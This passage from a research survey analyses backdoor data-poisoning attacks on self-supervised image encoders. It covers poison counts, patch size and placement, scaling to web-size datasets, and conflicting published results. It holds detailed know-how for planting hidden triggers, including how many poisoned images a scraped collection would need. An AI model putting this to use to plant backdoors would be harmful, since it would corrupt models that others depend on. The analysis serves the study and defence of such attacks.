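If SSL-Backdoor survived at a setting that stops CorruptEncoder, it would be very hard to argue that both attacks depend on matching different views. If it failed, the result would be more ambiguous, because neighboring crops also make the dog easier to match, so the patch would help the encoder less. To rule out that explanation, a researcher could choose the crops of each poisoned picture directly, keeping the overlap between views constant and varying only whether the patch appears in both.

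## How many poisoned images are needed

A low poisoning rate can still mean that a large share of the target category's images are poisoned, because the category is only a small part of the pretraining set. The table below compares the number of poisoned images with the total number of images in the pretraining set and the number in the target category. Most of the counts are approximate.

| Attack and pretraining set | Poisoned images | Share of the whole set | Compared with the category's own pictures | Target-category pictures the attacker used |
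|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 650 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100, highest rate | 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 1,300 |
| SSL-Backdoor, full ImageNet, Rottweilers | 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% | 1,300 |
| SSL-Backdoor, full ImageNet, ten kinds of cat | 1,300 | 0.1% | 10% of each | 130 of each |
| CorruptEncoder, 100 categories including the target | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 3 |
| CorruptEncoder, 100 categories without the target | 650 | 0.5% | No such pictures | 3 |
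| CorruptEncoder, full ImageNet | 6,400 | 0.5% | 500% | 3 |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 650 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5% | 50% | 2,500 |

SSL-Backdoor alters images already in the category, so poisoning 50% of them leaves only half of the category clean. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment add composite images without changing the category's own, so the number of poisoned images can exceed 100% of the category's original size.

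The last row gives 5%, but Chen and colleagues report a rate of 0.5% for both datasets, with about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100 and about 2,500 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 2,500 is 5% of them, and 0.5% would be 250.

The count of 2,500 poisoned images is probably right, and the stated rate, which implies only 250, is probably wrong. Each composite contains one reference image, so 250 composites could use at most 250 reference images, yet the attack kept improving until the attacker had about 1,000. Also, 2,500 is half of a CIFAR-10 category, just as 650 is half of an ImageNet-100 category. Chen and colleagues may have kept the share of the category fixed and carried the percentage over from ImageNet-100 by mistake. Their CLIP experiment has a similar discrepancy. They describe 250 poisoned images as 0.05% of the training data, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%.

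### Lowering the poisoning rate

Saha and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor at several poisoning rates on ImageNet-100, using MoCo v2 and a probe trained on 1% of the labels. Poisoning the whole category, which is a rate of 1%, produced an average of 1,683 false positives, an attack success rate of 34.0%. At 0.5%, the average fell to 461, or 9.3%. False positives kept falling at 0.2% and 0.1%, and at 0.05%, about 65 images, the poisoned encoder hardly differed from a clean one.

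The second 650 poisoned images added almost three times as many false positives as the first 650. One possible reason is that the encoder must train on many patched images before it relies on the patch. Another is that poisoning the whole category leaves no Rottweiler pictures without the patch. The experiment adds patched pictures and removes clean ones at the same time, so it can't separate these explanations. Adding 650 newly collected patched pictures to an untouched category would show the effect of the extra poison by itself.

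Clean accuracy at the 1% rate was 50.1%, about the same as for a clean encoder. That doesn't rule out damage to the target category, which makes up only 1% of the validation images. Misclassifying every unpatched Rottweiler would lower the average by at most one point.

Attacks that use composites seem to need fewer images than those that use patched pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder's success rate rose quickly with the poisoning rate and then leveled off, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Noisy Alignment passed 50% success on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or about 250 composites. In the same group's experiments, SSL-Backdoor needed about 650 patched pictures to reach 50.9% with MoCo v2.

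CorruptEncoder+ provides a more precise test of how many images have to contain the patch, because some of its poisoned images don't. Zhang and colleagues tried three mixtures on the pets task, always with 650 poisoned images in total:

| Composites with the patch | Poisoned images without the patch | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 (original CorruptEncoder) | 0 | 72.1 |
| 520 | 130 | 93.6 |
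| 390 | 260 | 94.3 |
| 260 | 390 | 88.4 |

With 260 patched composites, or 0.2% of the pretraining set, the attack did much better than the original did with 650. So a shortage of patched images doesn't explain the original attack's weakness on this task. The decline in the last row suggests that 260 patched composites is slightly too few.

### How many pictures of the target category

SSL-Backdoor needs a separate picture of the target category for every poisoned image, while CorruptEncoder makes hundreds of composites from three such pictures, called reference images. Zhang and colleagues found that more reference images make CorruptEncoder more successful, since the later classifier is then more likely to recognize at least some of the objects. CorruptEncoder+'s support images also help, but later ones add less. On the pets task, the first support image raised the success rate by 7.6 points,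 the next four by about 3.5 points each, and the last five by less than one point each, to a final 97.9%.

Noisy Alignment could use far more images, since its success rate stopped improving only at roughly 1,000 reference images, a fifth of the training images in a CIFAR-10 category. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate could use fewer.

This difference hardly matters for a common category, because 650 photographs of Rottweilers are easy to find online. It matters more for a rare animal or a new product, where only a handful of pictures may exist. Even then, an attacker using CorruptEncoder has to get hundreds of composites into the pretraining set.

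### Rate, count or share of the category

On ImageNet-100, doubling the number of poisoned images also doubles their share of the pretraining set and their number relative to the size of the targeted category. Experiments on that dataset alone therefore can't separate the effects of these three quantities. Comparing pretraining sets of different sizes could separate them, at least in principle.

In SSL-Backdoor, poisoning a whole category takes about 1,300 images on both ImageNet-100 and the full ImageNet, which is 1% of the first dataset and 0.1% of the second. The attack's success rate was 34.0% on ImageNet-100, averaged over several targets, and 2.0% for Rottweilers on the full ImageNet. The poisoning rate therefore seems to matter more than the number of poisoned images.

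However, the full ImageNet has many more dog breeds, and the classifier put many patched images in those instead. Accuracy on patched images includes those errors. With 650 poisoned Rottweilers on ImageNet-100, it was 35.1%, compared with 46.4% for a clean encoder, so the classifier lost 24% of its correct answers. With 1,300 on the full ImageNet, it was 19.5% instead of 25.1%, a loss of 22%. The relative loss was about the same on the full ImageNet, where the poisoning rate was a fifth as high but there were twice as many poisoned images. This is only one run on each dataset, but it suggests that the number of poisoned images matters as well as the rate.

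The number and rate of poisoned images can't determine the damage by themselves, since 6,500 patched images spread over random categories did less damage than 650 from one category. With composite images, the share of the category that is poisoned can't be essential either, since CorruptEncoder succeeded 89.9% of the time against African hunting dogs, a category with no images of its own in the pretraining set.

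Zhang and colleagues also pretrained encoders on ImageNet subsets of several sizes that excluded the later task's 100 categories, and therefore the target category. The attack had a high success rate at every size. It also worked on other image collections. With a different set of 100 ImageNet categories, the success rate was 96.9% for MoCo v2 and 91.0% for MSF. For MSF, it was 93.5% on MSCOCO and 99.8% on SUN397.

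On the full ImageNet, which does include African hunting dogs, the success rate was only 74.9%, even with ten times as many composites. Either the clean pictures of these dogs or the larger, more varied dataset weakened the attack.

Dai and colleagues favor the first explanation. They re-ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the target and a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 500 images. CorruptEncoder did no better than chance. They argue that it relies on the target category being absent from the pretraining set, because many clean truck images interfere with the link between the patch and the category.

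Taken as a general rule, this conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' main results. Their pretraining data had about two clean pictures of Greater Swiss Mountain dogs for every composite, yet the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time. A weaker version of the argument could still hold, since CIFAR-10 has about ten clean trucks for every composite. But the full ImageNet had about five composites for every clean African hunting dog, and the attack did worse there than with the Swiss Mountain dogs. The ratio of poisoned to clean pictures therefore can't explain all three results, though the target categories also differed.

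Noisy Alignment's results are even harder to reconcile with the argument. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, its success rate was above 88% with all four training methods, using the same clean truck images and poisoning rate. So clean pictures of the target category don't stop composites in general. They may be a greater obstacle when an attacker has only three reference objects, if these end up far from the thousands of other trucks in the feature space.

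Dai and colleagues' re-run used a poisoning rate of 1%, a fifth of what Chen and colleagues actually used on CIFAR-10. Noisy Alignment still did better in the re-run than in the original experiments, where its success rate was 73% to 86%. SSL-Backdoor did worse, with a success rate of 13% to 39% in the re-run, compared with 40% to 69% originally. The training programs also differed, but these results are what one would expect if Noisy Alignment needs only a few hundred poisoned images and SSL-Backdoor needs a large share of the category.

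### Collections of a billion pictures

The difference between rate and count matters more at web scale. SSL-Backdoor stopped working on ImageNet-100 at a rate of 0.05%, or about 65 pictures. The Instagram collection that Kaiming He and colleagues used has 940 million pictures, and 0.05% of that is 470,000. An attacker would need to add more than that many patched photographs of one category if success depends on the rate, but a few hundred might be enough if it depends on the count.

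Saha and colleagues consider the second possibility realistic. They point out that a larger collection has more pictures of each category, so even a very low poisoning rate can mean many poisoned images. They suggest that an attacker might succeed with only a few hundred. Their experiments don't test this, because every ImageNet category has about 1,300 pictures, no matter how many categories are included.

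Zhang and colleagues' runs on sets of different sizes are the closest evidence, but their largest set was the full ImageNet, which is more than 700 times smaller than the Instagram collection. For the full ImageNet, they increased the number of composites along with the size of the dataset. The result therefore supports the claim that an attacker can succeed against a larger set by releasing proportionally more poison, but not the claim that 650 composites would be enough for a set of any size.

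A fixed number of poisoned images may also become less effective when a larger dataset gets fewer training passes. In 200 passes over ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 makes 130,000 positive pairs from 650 poisoned images. A developer who had enough compute for only two passes over a billion images would make 1,300 pairs from the same poisoned images, and would train on far more clean images between them. The attacker would probably need many more poisoned images to make up for this, even if the poisoning rate had no effect.

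A better test would keep the number of composites at 650 and enlarge the clean part of the pretraining set in stages, once with the target category present and once without it. One series of runs would fix the number of passes over the data, and another would fix the total number of training steps. If the success rate stayed high in both series, attacks on web-scale collections would need few poisoned images.

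An attacker also can't count on every posted picture being collected. Saha and colleagues assume only that some of the poisoned images will reach the pretraining set, and mention that several attackers could work together to release more. If a scraper collects one posted picture in ten, an attacker has to post 6,500 to get 650 into the set.

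## How the patch's size, look and placement matter

The attacker must also choose the patch's size, look and placement. Researchers have tested these choices less thoroughly than the number of poisoned images.

### How small the patch can be

SSL-Backdoor and Noisy Alignment use a 50-pixel patch, which covers 5.0% of the area of a test image 224 pixels wide. CorruptEncoder's 40-pixel patch covers 3.2% of the same area. For CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, Chen and colleagues shrink the patch to 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the area.

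Smaller patches can work too. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder has a high success rate once the patch is wider than about 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the image. Noisy Alignment's success rate passes 50% with a 30-pixel patch (1.8% of the image), compared with 84.8% at its usual 50 pixels. The two groups used different reference images and different standards of success, so these thresholds don't show that CorruptEncoder works better with small patches.

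An encoder can sometimes detect a patch smaller than the 20-pixel threshold. When Zhang and colleagues attacked CLIP, they used a patch 16 pixels wide and added 500 poisoned pictures with captions to a training set of 500,000. The success rate ranged from 57.0% for Rottweilers to 97.7% for street signs. Captions name the category directly, which makes the patch much easier to learn.

The crop calculation behind CorruptEncoder doesn't predict a lower limit on patch size. A smaller patch fits inside more crops, so *p*, the chance that two crops capture the object and the patch separately, rises as the patch shrinks. In the earlier example, with a 150-pixel object in a composite of 300 by 150 pixels, *p* is 1.1% for a 60-pixel patch, 1.8% for 40 pixels and 2.7% for 20. If *p* alone determined success, a single pixel would be the best patch, but the calculation leaves out whether the encoder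 can detect the patch once it is in the view.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from how a ResNet-18 builds its features. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of local features, spaced 32 pixels apart, and averages them. A 20-pixel patch is narrower than that spacing, so it strongly affects only a few of the 49 positions, and averaging dilutes its effect.

Patches that cover similar shares of an image can also differ in effect. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted an 8-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 pictures, a clean BYOL encoder's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 54.3%. A 50-pixel patch, which covers a similar share of an ImageNet-100 picture, lowered accuracy only from 65.7% to 60.6%. Dai and colleagues likewise describe SSL-Backdoor as highly sensitive to the dataset's resolution.

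### What cropping does to the patch's size

During training, the encoder rarely sees the patch at the size the attacker chose, because enlarging a crop also enlarges the patch. If a 40-pixel patch lies inside a crop 95 pixels wide, its width in the view is

$$40 \times \frac{224}{95} \approx 94 \text{ pixels}$$

It then fills about 18% of the view, compared with 3.2% of a test image.

The table extends this calculation to other poisoned images, using square crops that cover at least 20% of the picture, as in MoCo v2. It counts only crops that contain the whole patch and, for composites, stay out of the target half. Chen and colleagues don't fix the size of a composite, so the rows for Noisy Alignment use an assumed width of 224 pixels for each half.

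| Patch and poisoned image | Share of a view, smallest crop (%) | Share of a view, largest crop (%) | Share of a test image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, 50 pixels, photograph of 224 × 224 | 24.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| CorruptEncoder, 40 pixels, composite of 300 × 150 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| CorruptEncoder, 40 pixels, composite of 600 × 300 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Noisy Alignment, 50 pixels, composite of 448 × 224 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
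| Noisy Alignment, 30 pixels, composite of 448 × 224 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In most rows, the patch on a test image is no larger than the smallest one in these training views. The attack can still work because the two views of a pair usually show the patch at different sizes, and matching them teaches the encoder to recognize it across a range of sizes. If the test patch were far below that range, the attack would depend on the encoder recognizing a smaller patch than it had learned from.

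The two CorruptEncoder rows differ only in the size of the reference object. Zhang and colleagues keep each object at its original size and the patch at 40 pixels, so a dog cut from a large photograph gives a large composite in which the patch is relatively small. With only three reference objects, the choice of photographs affects the patch's relative size in training, which could account for some of the variation between target categories.

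Published tests of patch size seem to use the same size in pretraining and testing, so a low success rate with a small patch could mean either that the encoder never learned the patch or that the patch was too faint in the test images. A researcher could distinguish these explanations without new pretraining by taking one poisoned encoder and shrinking the patch only in the test images.

### Larger patches and repeated patches

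The supplement to Tejankar and colleagues' paper contains the only detailed figures for patches wider than 50 pixels. They ran SSL-Backdoor on BYOL with Rottweilers as the target and a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

| Patch width (pixels) | Share of the image (%) | Success rate (%) | Accuracy on patched images, clean encoder (%) | Accuracy on patched images, poisoned encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
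| 50 | 5.0 | 38.9 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| 75 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 50.1 | 45.6 | 20.4 |

Doubling the width from 50 to 100 pixels helped the attack, but 75 pixels did worse than 50. The dip may be noise, since the success rate at checkpoints saved over the last 60 passes of the 50-pixel run varied from 28.7% to 38.9%, a wider range than the gap between the 50- and 75-pixel results. The larger patches could also go anywhere in the picture, while the 50-pixel patch stayed away from the edges, so crops cut the larger ones off more often.

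Large patches have drawbacks for the attacker. A 100-pixel patch lowers a clean encoder's accuracy by about 20 points just by hiding part of the picture, and people would notice it more easily in the training images.

Tejankar and colleagues also tried pasting the 50-pixel patch five times on each poisoned image, covering about 25% of its area. They used MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo, with a vision transformer as the encoder. Averaged over ten target categories, the success rate was 34.5% with one patch and only slightly higher, 40.3%, with five.

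This result is also modest evidence in the dispute over how the attack works, suggesting that it relies on pairs in which both views contain the patch. With five patches on each dog, far fewer crops show the dog without a patch. If SSL-Backdoor depended on matching such a crop with one that contains the patch, repeating the patch should have weakened the attack, but it became slightly stronger. The six-point gain could have other causes.

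### Color and pattern

Zhang and colleagues compared white, purple and multicolored patches for CorruptEncoder. The multicolored patch had the highest success rate, and they explain that this is because it is more distinctive among the pretraining images. A white square would be less distinctive because ordinary photographs contain paper, windows and signs.

The patch's internal pattern may matter as well as its rarity. The white and purple patches are plain, and the color changes in training can turn a purple square blue or grey, but a multicolored patch keeps its arrangement of light and dark areas even without color. Comparing a patterned grey patch with a plain patch of a very rare color would separate the two explanations, but the published comparison includes only the white, purple and multicolored patches.

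Multicolored patches also differ in the size of their colored areas. Saha and colleagues enlarge a 4 by 4 grid, so each colored area of a 50-pixel patch is about 12 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues give every pixel of their patch a random value. Blurring affects such fine detail more than it affects broad areas of color, though enlarging a crop makes the detail coarser.

When Zhang and colleagues re-ran SSL-Backdoor with their own patch, the attack's success rate on the pretraining categories was 5.5%. Saha and colleagues had averaged 12.2% with MoCo v2 and the same share of labels. The re-run used a smaller patch, a finer pattern and a different target category, any of which could have lowered the rate.

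A trigger can be blended into the picture instead of added as a patch. Noisy Alignment reached 88.2% with a blended trigger and 82.3% with a patch in the same test.

### Placement on the poisoned images

SSL-Backdoor pastes its patch at a random position, probably always within the middle half of the picture, both horizontally and vertically. Tejankar and colleagues, who generate their poison as Saha and colleagues did for SSL-Backdoor, keep the patch in that area by leaving a margin of 25% on every side.

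The margin greatly affects how often a view contains the whole patch. Crops 150 pixels wide from a 224-pixel picture cover 45% of its area. All of these crops contain the whole of a 50-pixel patch at the center, about 57% do if the patch is as far off center as the margin allows, and almost none do if it is in the corner of the picture. This would explain why SSL-Backdoor nearly failed on CIFAR-10 in the earlier test that fixed the patch in the lower right corner.

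Zhang and colleagues tested patch placement in composites. They kept the reference object at the edge of the background and placed the patch anywhere in the picture, anywhere outside the object's rectangle, or at the calculated optimum in the center of the free area. The optimum had the highest success rate. The results were similar when they moved the object instead.

The crop calculation predicts large differences between the three. In the 300 by 150 composite, a crop of side *s* that stays in the free half and contains a centered 40-pixel patch can slide over a distance of min(*s* − 40, 150 − *s*) in each direction. If the patch is placed at random in that half, the average distance is

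$$\frac{(s - 40)(150 - s)}{110}$$

For a crop of 95 pixels, the distance is 55 pixels with a centered patch and averages 27.5 pixels with a randomly placed one. Over all crop sizes, *p* is 1.8% for the centered patch, 0.7% for a patch placed at random in the free half, and 0.3% for one placed anywhere in the composite.

The experiment agrees with the calculation that the center is best, but this is weak confirmation because a patch near the border of the composite drops out of many views and should do worse under almost any account of the attack. A harder test would be to place the patch right next to the object, which is the worst position according to the calculation. If that patch worked nearly as well as a centered one, separate views of the object and the patch would matter less than Zhang and colleagues suppose. They don't report a test of this position alone.

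In their main experiments, they place the patch at random within the central quarter of the free area rather than at the exact center, because a fixed position would be easier to detect. Keeping the patch within the middle half of that area in each direction lowers *p* by only about a tenth in the same example.

The best evidence for the calculation comes from the size of the background. Success peaked when the background was twice as wide as the object in side-by-side composites, and twice as tall in stacked ones. The calculation had given the same ratio, and it is less likely to match a specific number by luck than to match which of three placements is best. However, the rougher argument in the earlier version of the paper also gives a ratio of two, so the peak doesn't confirm the detailed formula.

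Widening the background also makes the patch relatively smaller. In the example, a 40-pixel patch covers 4.7% of a composite 1.5 times as wide as the object, 3.6% at twice the width and 2.4% at three times the width. Crops scale with the picture, so the patch looks smaller in views of a wide composite. Some of the decline beyond a ratio of two could therefore come from the smaller patch rather than the layout. Enlarging the patch along with the background would separate these effects.

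Noisy Alignment's success differs between a single arrangement of the halves and a random mixture, which fits the calculation less well. A crop that stays inside one half looks the same whichever side the other half is on. Only crops that cross the join between the halves can differ between arrangements, and the calculation counts those as useless. If the gap isn't just variation between training runs, these mixed crops must affect the attack. The localized-cropping results for CorruptEncoder also suggested that views containing the patch and a small part of the object can help.

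### Patches on the test images

Saha and colleagues paste the patch at random places on the test images, so their success rates are averages over many positions. None of the three attack papers reports success rates by position. Averaging the grid of local features should make an encoder fairly insensitive to where the patch is, except at the very edge. A patch that covers the main object might still work better than one in a corner, because it also hides evidence for the correct category.

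No one seems to have tested this kind of poisoning with printed patches on photographed objects. Saha and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian when someone shows the trigger to its camera, but they add every patch digitally. Their patches are upright, evenly lit, fully visible and always 50 pixels wide. The standard SimCLR and MoCo v2 training alterations would prepare an encoder for some of the changes a camera makes to a patch, such as those in size, color and sharpness. They don't include rotation, so a tilted patch might work much less well.

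Recent work hasn't filled these gaps. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studies the type and size of the trigger, but for models that learn to group unlabeled images. It reports how badly the trigger disrupts the groups, a measure that isn't comparable with an attack success rate.

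## Why published success rates disagree

On ImageNet-100, published success rates for SSL-Backdoor run from about 1% to 70%. CorruptEncoder's results range from chance level to 96%. Noisy Alignment is the only one of the three attacks that has worked about as well for another group as for its inventors.

Most re-runs of SSL-Backdoor come from researchers who needed a baseline for a new attack, so they had little reason to tune the old one. Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* all re-ran it as a baseline. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also did so in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, which introduced BLTO. BLTO uses a small network, trained against a simulated victim, to add a faint pattern to each picture.

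Dai and colleagues, who were not promoting an attack of their own, compared six attacks in one framework: SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder, Noisy Alignment, PoisonedEncoder, CTRL and BLTO. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with trucks as the target category, and trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam for 600 passes over the data. They then tested four of the attacks on ImageNet-100, leaving out PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder because both had failed on CIFAR-10.

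The table below gives success rates in percent on ImageNet-100, except for Zhang and colleagues, who used their own set of 100 ImageNet categories. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Attack | Who ran it | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Saha and colleagues (original) | 9.3 | 29.1 | – | – |
| SSL-Backdoor | Zhang and colleagues | 5.5 | – | – | – |
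| SSL-Backdoor | *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* | – | 7.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Sun and colleagues | – | 13.9 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Chen and colleagues | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Dai and colleagues | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | Zhang and colleagues (original) | 96.2 | – | – | – |
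| CorruptEncoder+ | Chen and colleagues | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | Chen and colleagues (original) | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
| Noisy Alignment | Dai and colleagues | About 85 | Near 100 | Near 100 | Near 100 |

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the results differ just as much:

| Attack | Who ran it | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* | – | 46.2 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
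| SSL-Backdoor | Sun and colleagues | – | 17.0 | 12.9 | 20.8 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Chen and colleagues | 67.6 | 40.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Dai and colleagues | About 13 | About 39 | 13 to 39 | 13 to 39 |
| CorruptEncoder | Dai and colleagues | About 10 | About 10 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Noisy Alignment | Chen and colleagues (original) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| Noisy Alignment | Dai and colleagues | Over 88 | Near 100 | Over 88 | Near 100 |

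Li and colleagues also report SSL-Backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10 of 33.2% for SimCLR, 49.2% for BYOL and 53.1% for MoCo. These probably don't come from a separate set of runs. The SimCLR and MoCo rates, and the clean accuracies reported with them, match the earlier paper's figures for SimCLR and SimSiam respectively, and the two papers share several authors.

### How far the choice of category goes

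Zhang and colleagues' 5.5% success rate is compatible with the original results. They attacked a single category, and four of Saha and colleagues' ten category-patch pairs had lower success rates with the same share of labels. On a different task, Zhang and colleagues' rates for other categories were 8.0% for Rottweilers, 14.0% for ski masks, 14.3% for African hunting dogs and 18.3% for komondors. All of these fall within the range of the original results.

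One apparent disagreement comes from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, which cites the original attack's success rate on ImageNet-100 as 2% or less. That is much too low for ImageNet-100, but it matches the single Rottweiler run on the full ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues' success rate of 50.9% is harder to explain, because they used the same patches, patch size, number of poisoned images and encoder architecture as Saha and colleagues. The best of the ten original pairs reached only 27.7% with MoCo v2 and 10% of the labels, so the choice of category could explain the difference only if Chen and colleagues' category was more vulnerable than all ten of the original ones.

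The choice of category doesn't fully explain the differences at the low end either. Sun et al. and Dai et al. both attacked trucks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the success rate with BYOL was 17% in one study and 39% in the other.

### Labels, normalization and training length

The share of labels used for the probe makes too little difference to explain the disagreement. In the original experiments, using ten times as many labels raised the average success rate by at most about 13 points. Dai and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images as labeled data, yet they found the weakest attack.

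Chen and colleagues also normalize the features, scaling every vector to length 1, to stabilize training. A linear probe adds a constant for each category to the weighted sum of the features. Rescaling a vector doesn't change which weighted sum is largest, so for a given probe, normalization can change the prediction only through those constants. Normalization can also change the weights the probe learns. Neither effect seems likely to turn the original average of 12% into 51%, though checking this would take little compute, because the same encoder can be used with and without normalization.

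Training length is a more plausible cause. With MoCo v2, SSL-Backdoor's success rate was 9% after 200 passes in the original paper, 51% after 300 in Chen and colleagues' re-run, and about 1% after 600 in Dai and colleagues' re-run. Longer training alone can't explain both the large rise and the large fall, so something else must have differed too.

The number of passes is also a poor measure of training. Chen and colleagues used batches of 512 images, while Saha and colleagues used batches of 256. Chen and colleagues' 300 passes therefore updated the network about 74,000 times, compared with 99,000 in the original, even though their encoder saw each poisoned image 1.5 times as often. Their encoder had a clean accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 61.6% in the original. An encoder that recognizes the target category more reliably may link it more strongly to the patch, but Zhang and colleagues'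 attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time on an encoder with a clean accuracy of 70.2%.

### A patch that may have been too small

Dai and colleagues attribute SSL-Backdoor's failure on ImageNet-100 to image resolution. They kept the patch at a fixed size, so a patch that covers a good part of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture covers very little of a 224-pixel photograph.

Saha and colleagues' patch covers 5% of the photograph, but Dai and colleagues' measurements of image quality suggest that theirs was much smaller. They compared poisoned pictures with the originals using SSIM, which scores similarity window by window and averages the results, giving 1 for identical pictures. SSL-Backdoor scored 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.991 on ImageNet-100. If the area under the patch scored zero, a score of 0.991 would mean that the patch covered about 0.9% of the picture and was roughly 21 pixels wide. A 50-pixel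 patch like Saha and colleagues' would give the same score only if the covered area averaged 0.83, which is hard to believe of random colors pasted over a photograph.

If this estimate is right, the near-chance result is weak evidence about the original attack, which used a patch with several times the area. Dai and colleagues themselves suggest that larger images may need larger patches.

Patch size may also contribute to the spread in success rates on CIFAR-10. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* used a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, while Chen and colleagues used one of 8 by 8, or 6.25%. Chen and colleagues also seem to have used five times as many poisoned images, so their higher rates could come from either difference.

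Dai and colleagues' ImageNet-100 encoders were also weak. They reached a clean accuracy of 32% with MoCo v2 and 51% with BYOL, whereas Saha and colleagues' encoders had reached 62% and 73% with 10% of the labels and fewer passes. Poor features may have lowered SSL-Backdoor's success rate, although Noisy Alignment did very well on encoders trained the same way.

One result doesn't fit the small-patch explanation. With SimSiam on ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor's poison lowered the accuracy of the later classifier from 48.6% to 40.5%. Dai and colleagues suggest that SimSiam is sensitive to strong local disturbances, but it is hard to see how the same patch could be too faint to learn and yet strong enough to lower accuracy by eight points. The result comes from only one run, so the drop may be chance variation.

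### CorruptEncoder and the clean trucks

Dai and colleagues attribute CorruptEncoder's failure on CIFAR-10 to the clean trucks in the pretraining set, but Zhang and colleagues reported a 96.2% success rate for a category that was also in the pretraining set.

Chen and colleagues' re-run is also evidence against the explanation. Their pretraining set included the target category, and CorruptEncoder+ still reached success rates of 20% to 55%, compared with about 1% by chance.

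Dai and colleagues report CorruptEncoder's results only with the trucks present. Repeating the run without the trucks in the pretraining set would test their explanation directly.

They explain PoisonedEncoder's failure in the same way, but a simpler explanation is that the original attack targets particular test pictures and doesn't use a patch. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* gives this reason, having also found that the attack performed at chance level. When Zhang and colleagues adapted PoisonedEncoder to use a patch, it succeeded 44% to 77% of the time, depending on the task.

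CIFAR-10 is also an unusual test for CorruptEncoder, which Zhang and colleagues designed for full-sized photographs. Their 40-pixel patch is wider than a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture. Running the attack on CIFAR-10 means choosing a new patch size, cutting trucks out of tiny pictures and fitting a composite twice as wide as the truck into 32 pixels. Noisy Alignment has to fit its composites in much the same way and still worked, so small pictures alone don't make a composite attack fail. CorruptEncoder's shortage of reference objects may have lowered its success rate more than the clean trucks did.

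### Success that fades during training

Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate can rise early in training and then fall. In three trials on ImageNet-100, the rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs with both MoCo v2 and BYOL, and further training often lowered it. They saw a similar decline with CTRL. Their table reports results from the end of training instead of the best checkpoint, so its figures for CorruptEncoder+ come after any such decline.

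Building on Sun and colleagues' work, Chen and colleagues suspect that uniformity weakens the link between the patch and the reference images late in training. Uniformity is the tendency of contrastive training to spread the features of different pictures apart. Poisoned images are different pictures that share a patch, so spreading them apart works against any feature that records the patch.

The contrastive loss may explain why the pressure would come late. Each negative is weighted in proportion to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$, so similar negatives count most. Suppose the temperature is 0.2 and poisoned views have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. The 330 or so poisoned vectors in MoCo v2's queue then account for about 1% of the total pressure on a poisoned view early in training, when ordinary pictures might still have a similarity of 0.6 with it. They account for about 22% once the ordinary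 pictures have spread out to a similarity of zero.

This can't be the full explanation, because BYOL has no negatives and also showed the decline. Sun and colleagues argue that methods without negatives still spread pictures apart, by other means. Another possibility is that the three reference objects gradually drift away from the rest of their category. Zhang and colleagues developed CorruptEncoder+ to address this weakness.

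The decline accounts for only part of the gap between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 passes, well beyond the early peak, and CorruptEncoder+ still reached 97.8% on African hunting dogs. Chen and colleagues' trials peaked at no more than about 80%. Zhang and colleagues tested MoCo v2, SimCLR, MSF and SwAV but not BYOL, so there is no original BYOL result to contradict. Chen and colleagues' BYOL encoder may also have trained badly in this case, because its clean accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 80.1% for a clean encoder.

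The decline also doesn't explain the result on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues describe CorruptEncoder's success rate as staying around 10% with all four methods, which doesn't sound like an attack that worked at first and then faded. SSL-Backdoor may not have an early peak either. Sun and colleagues tracked how similar triggered pictures were to the target category while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10, and under SSL-Backdoor the similarity never became very high.

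### Patched images that cluster without changing category

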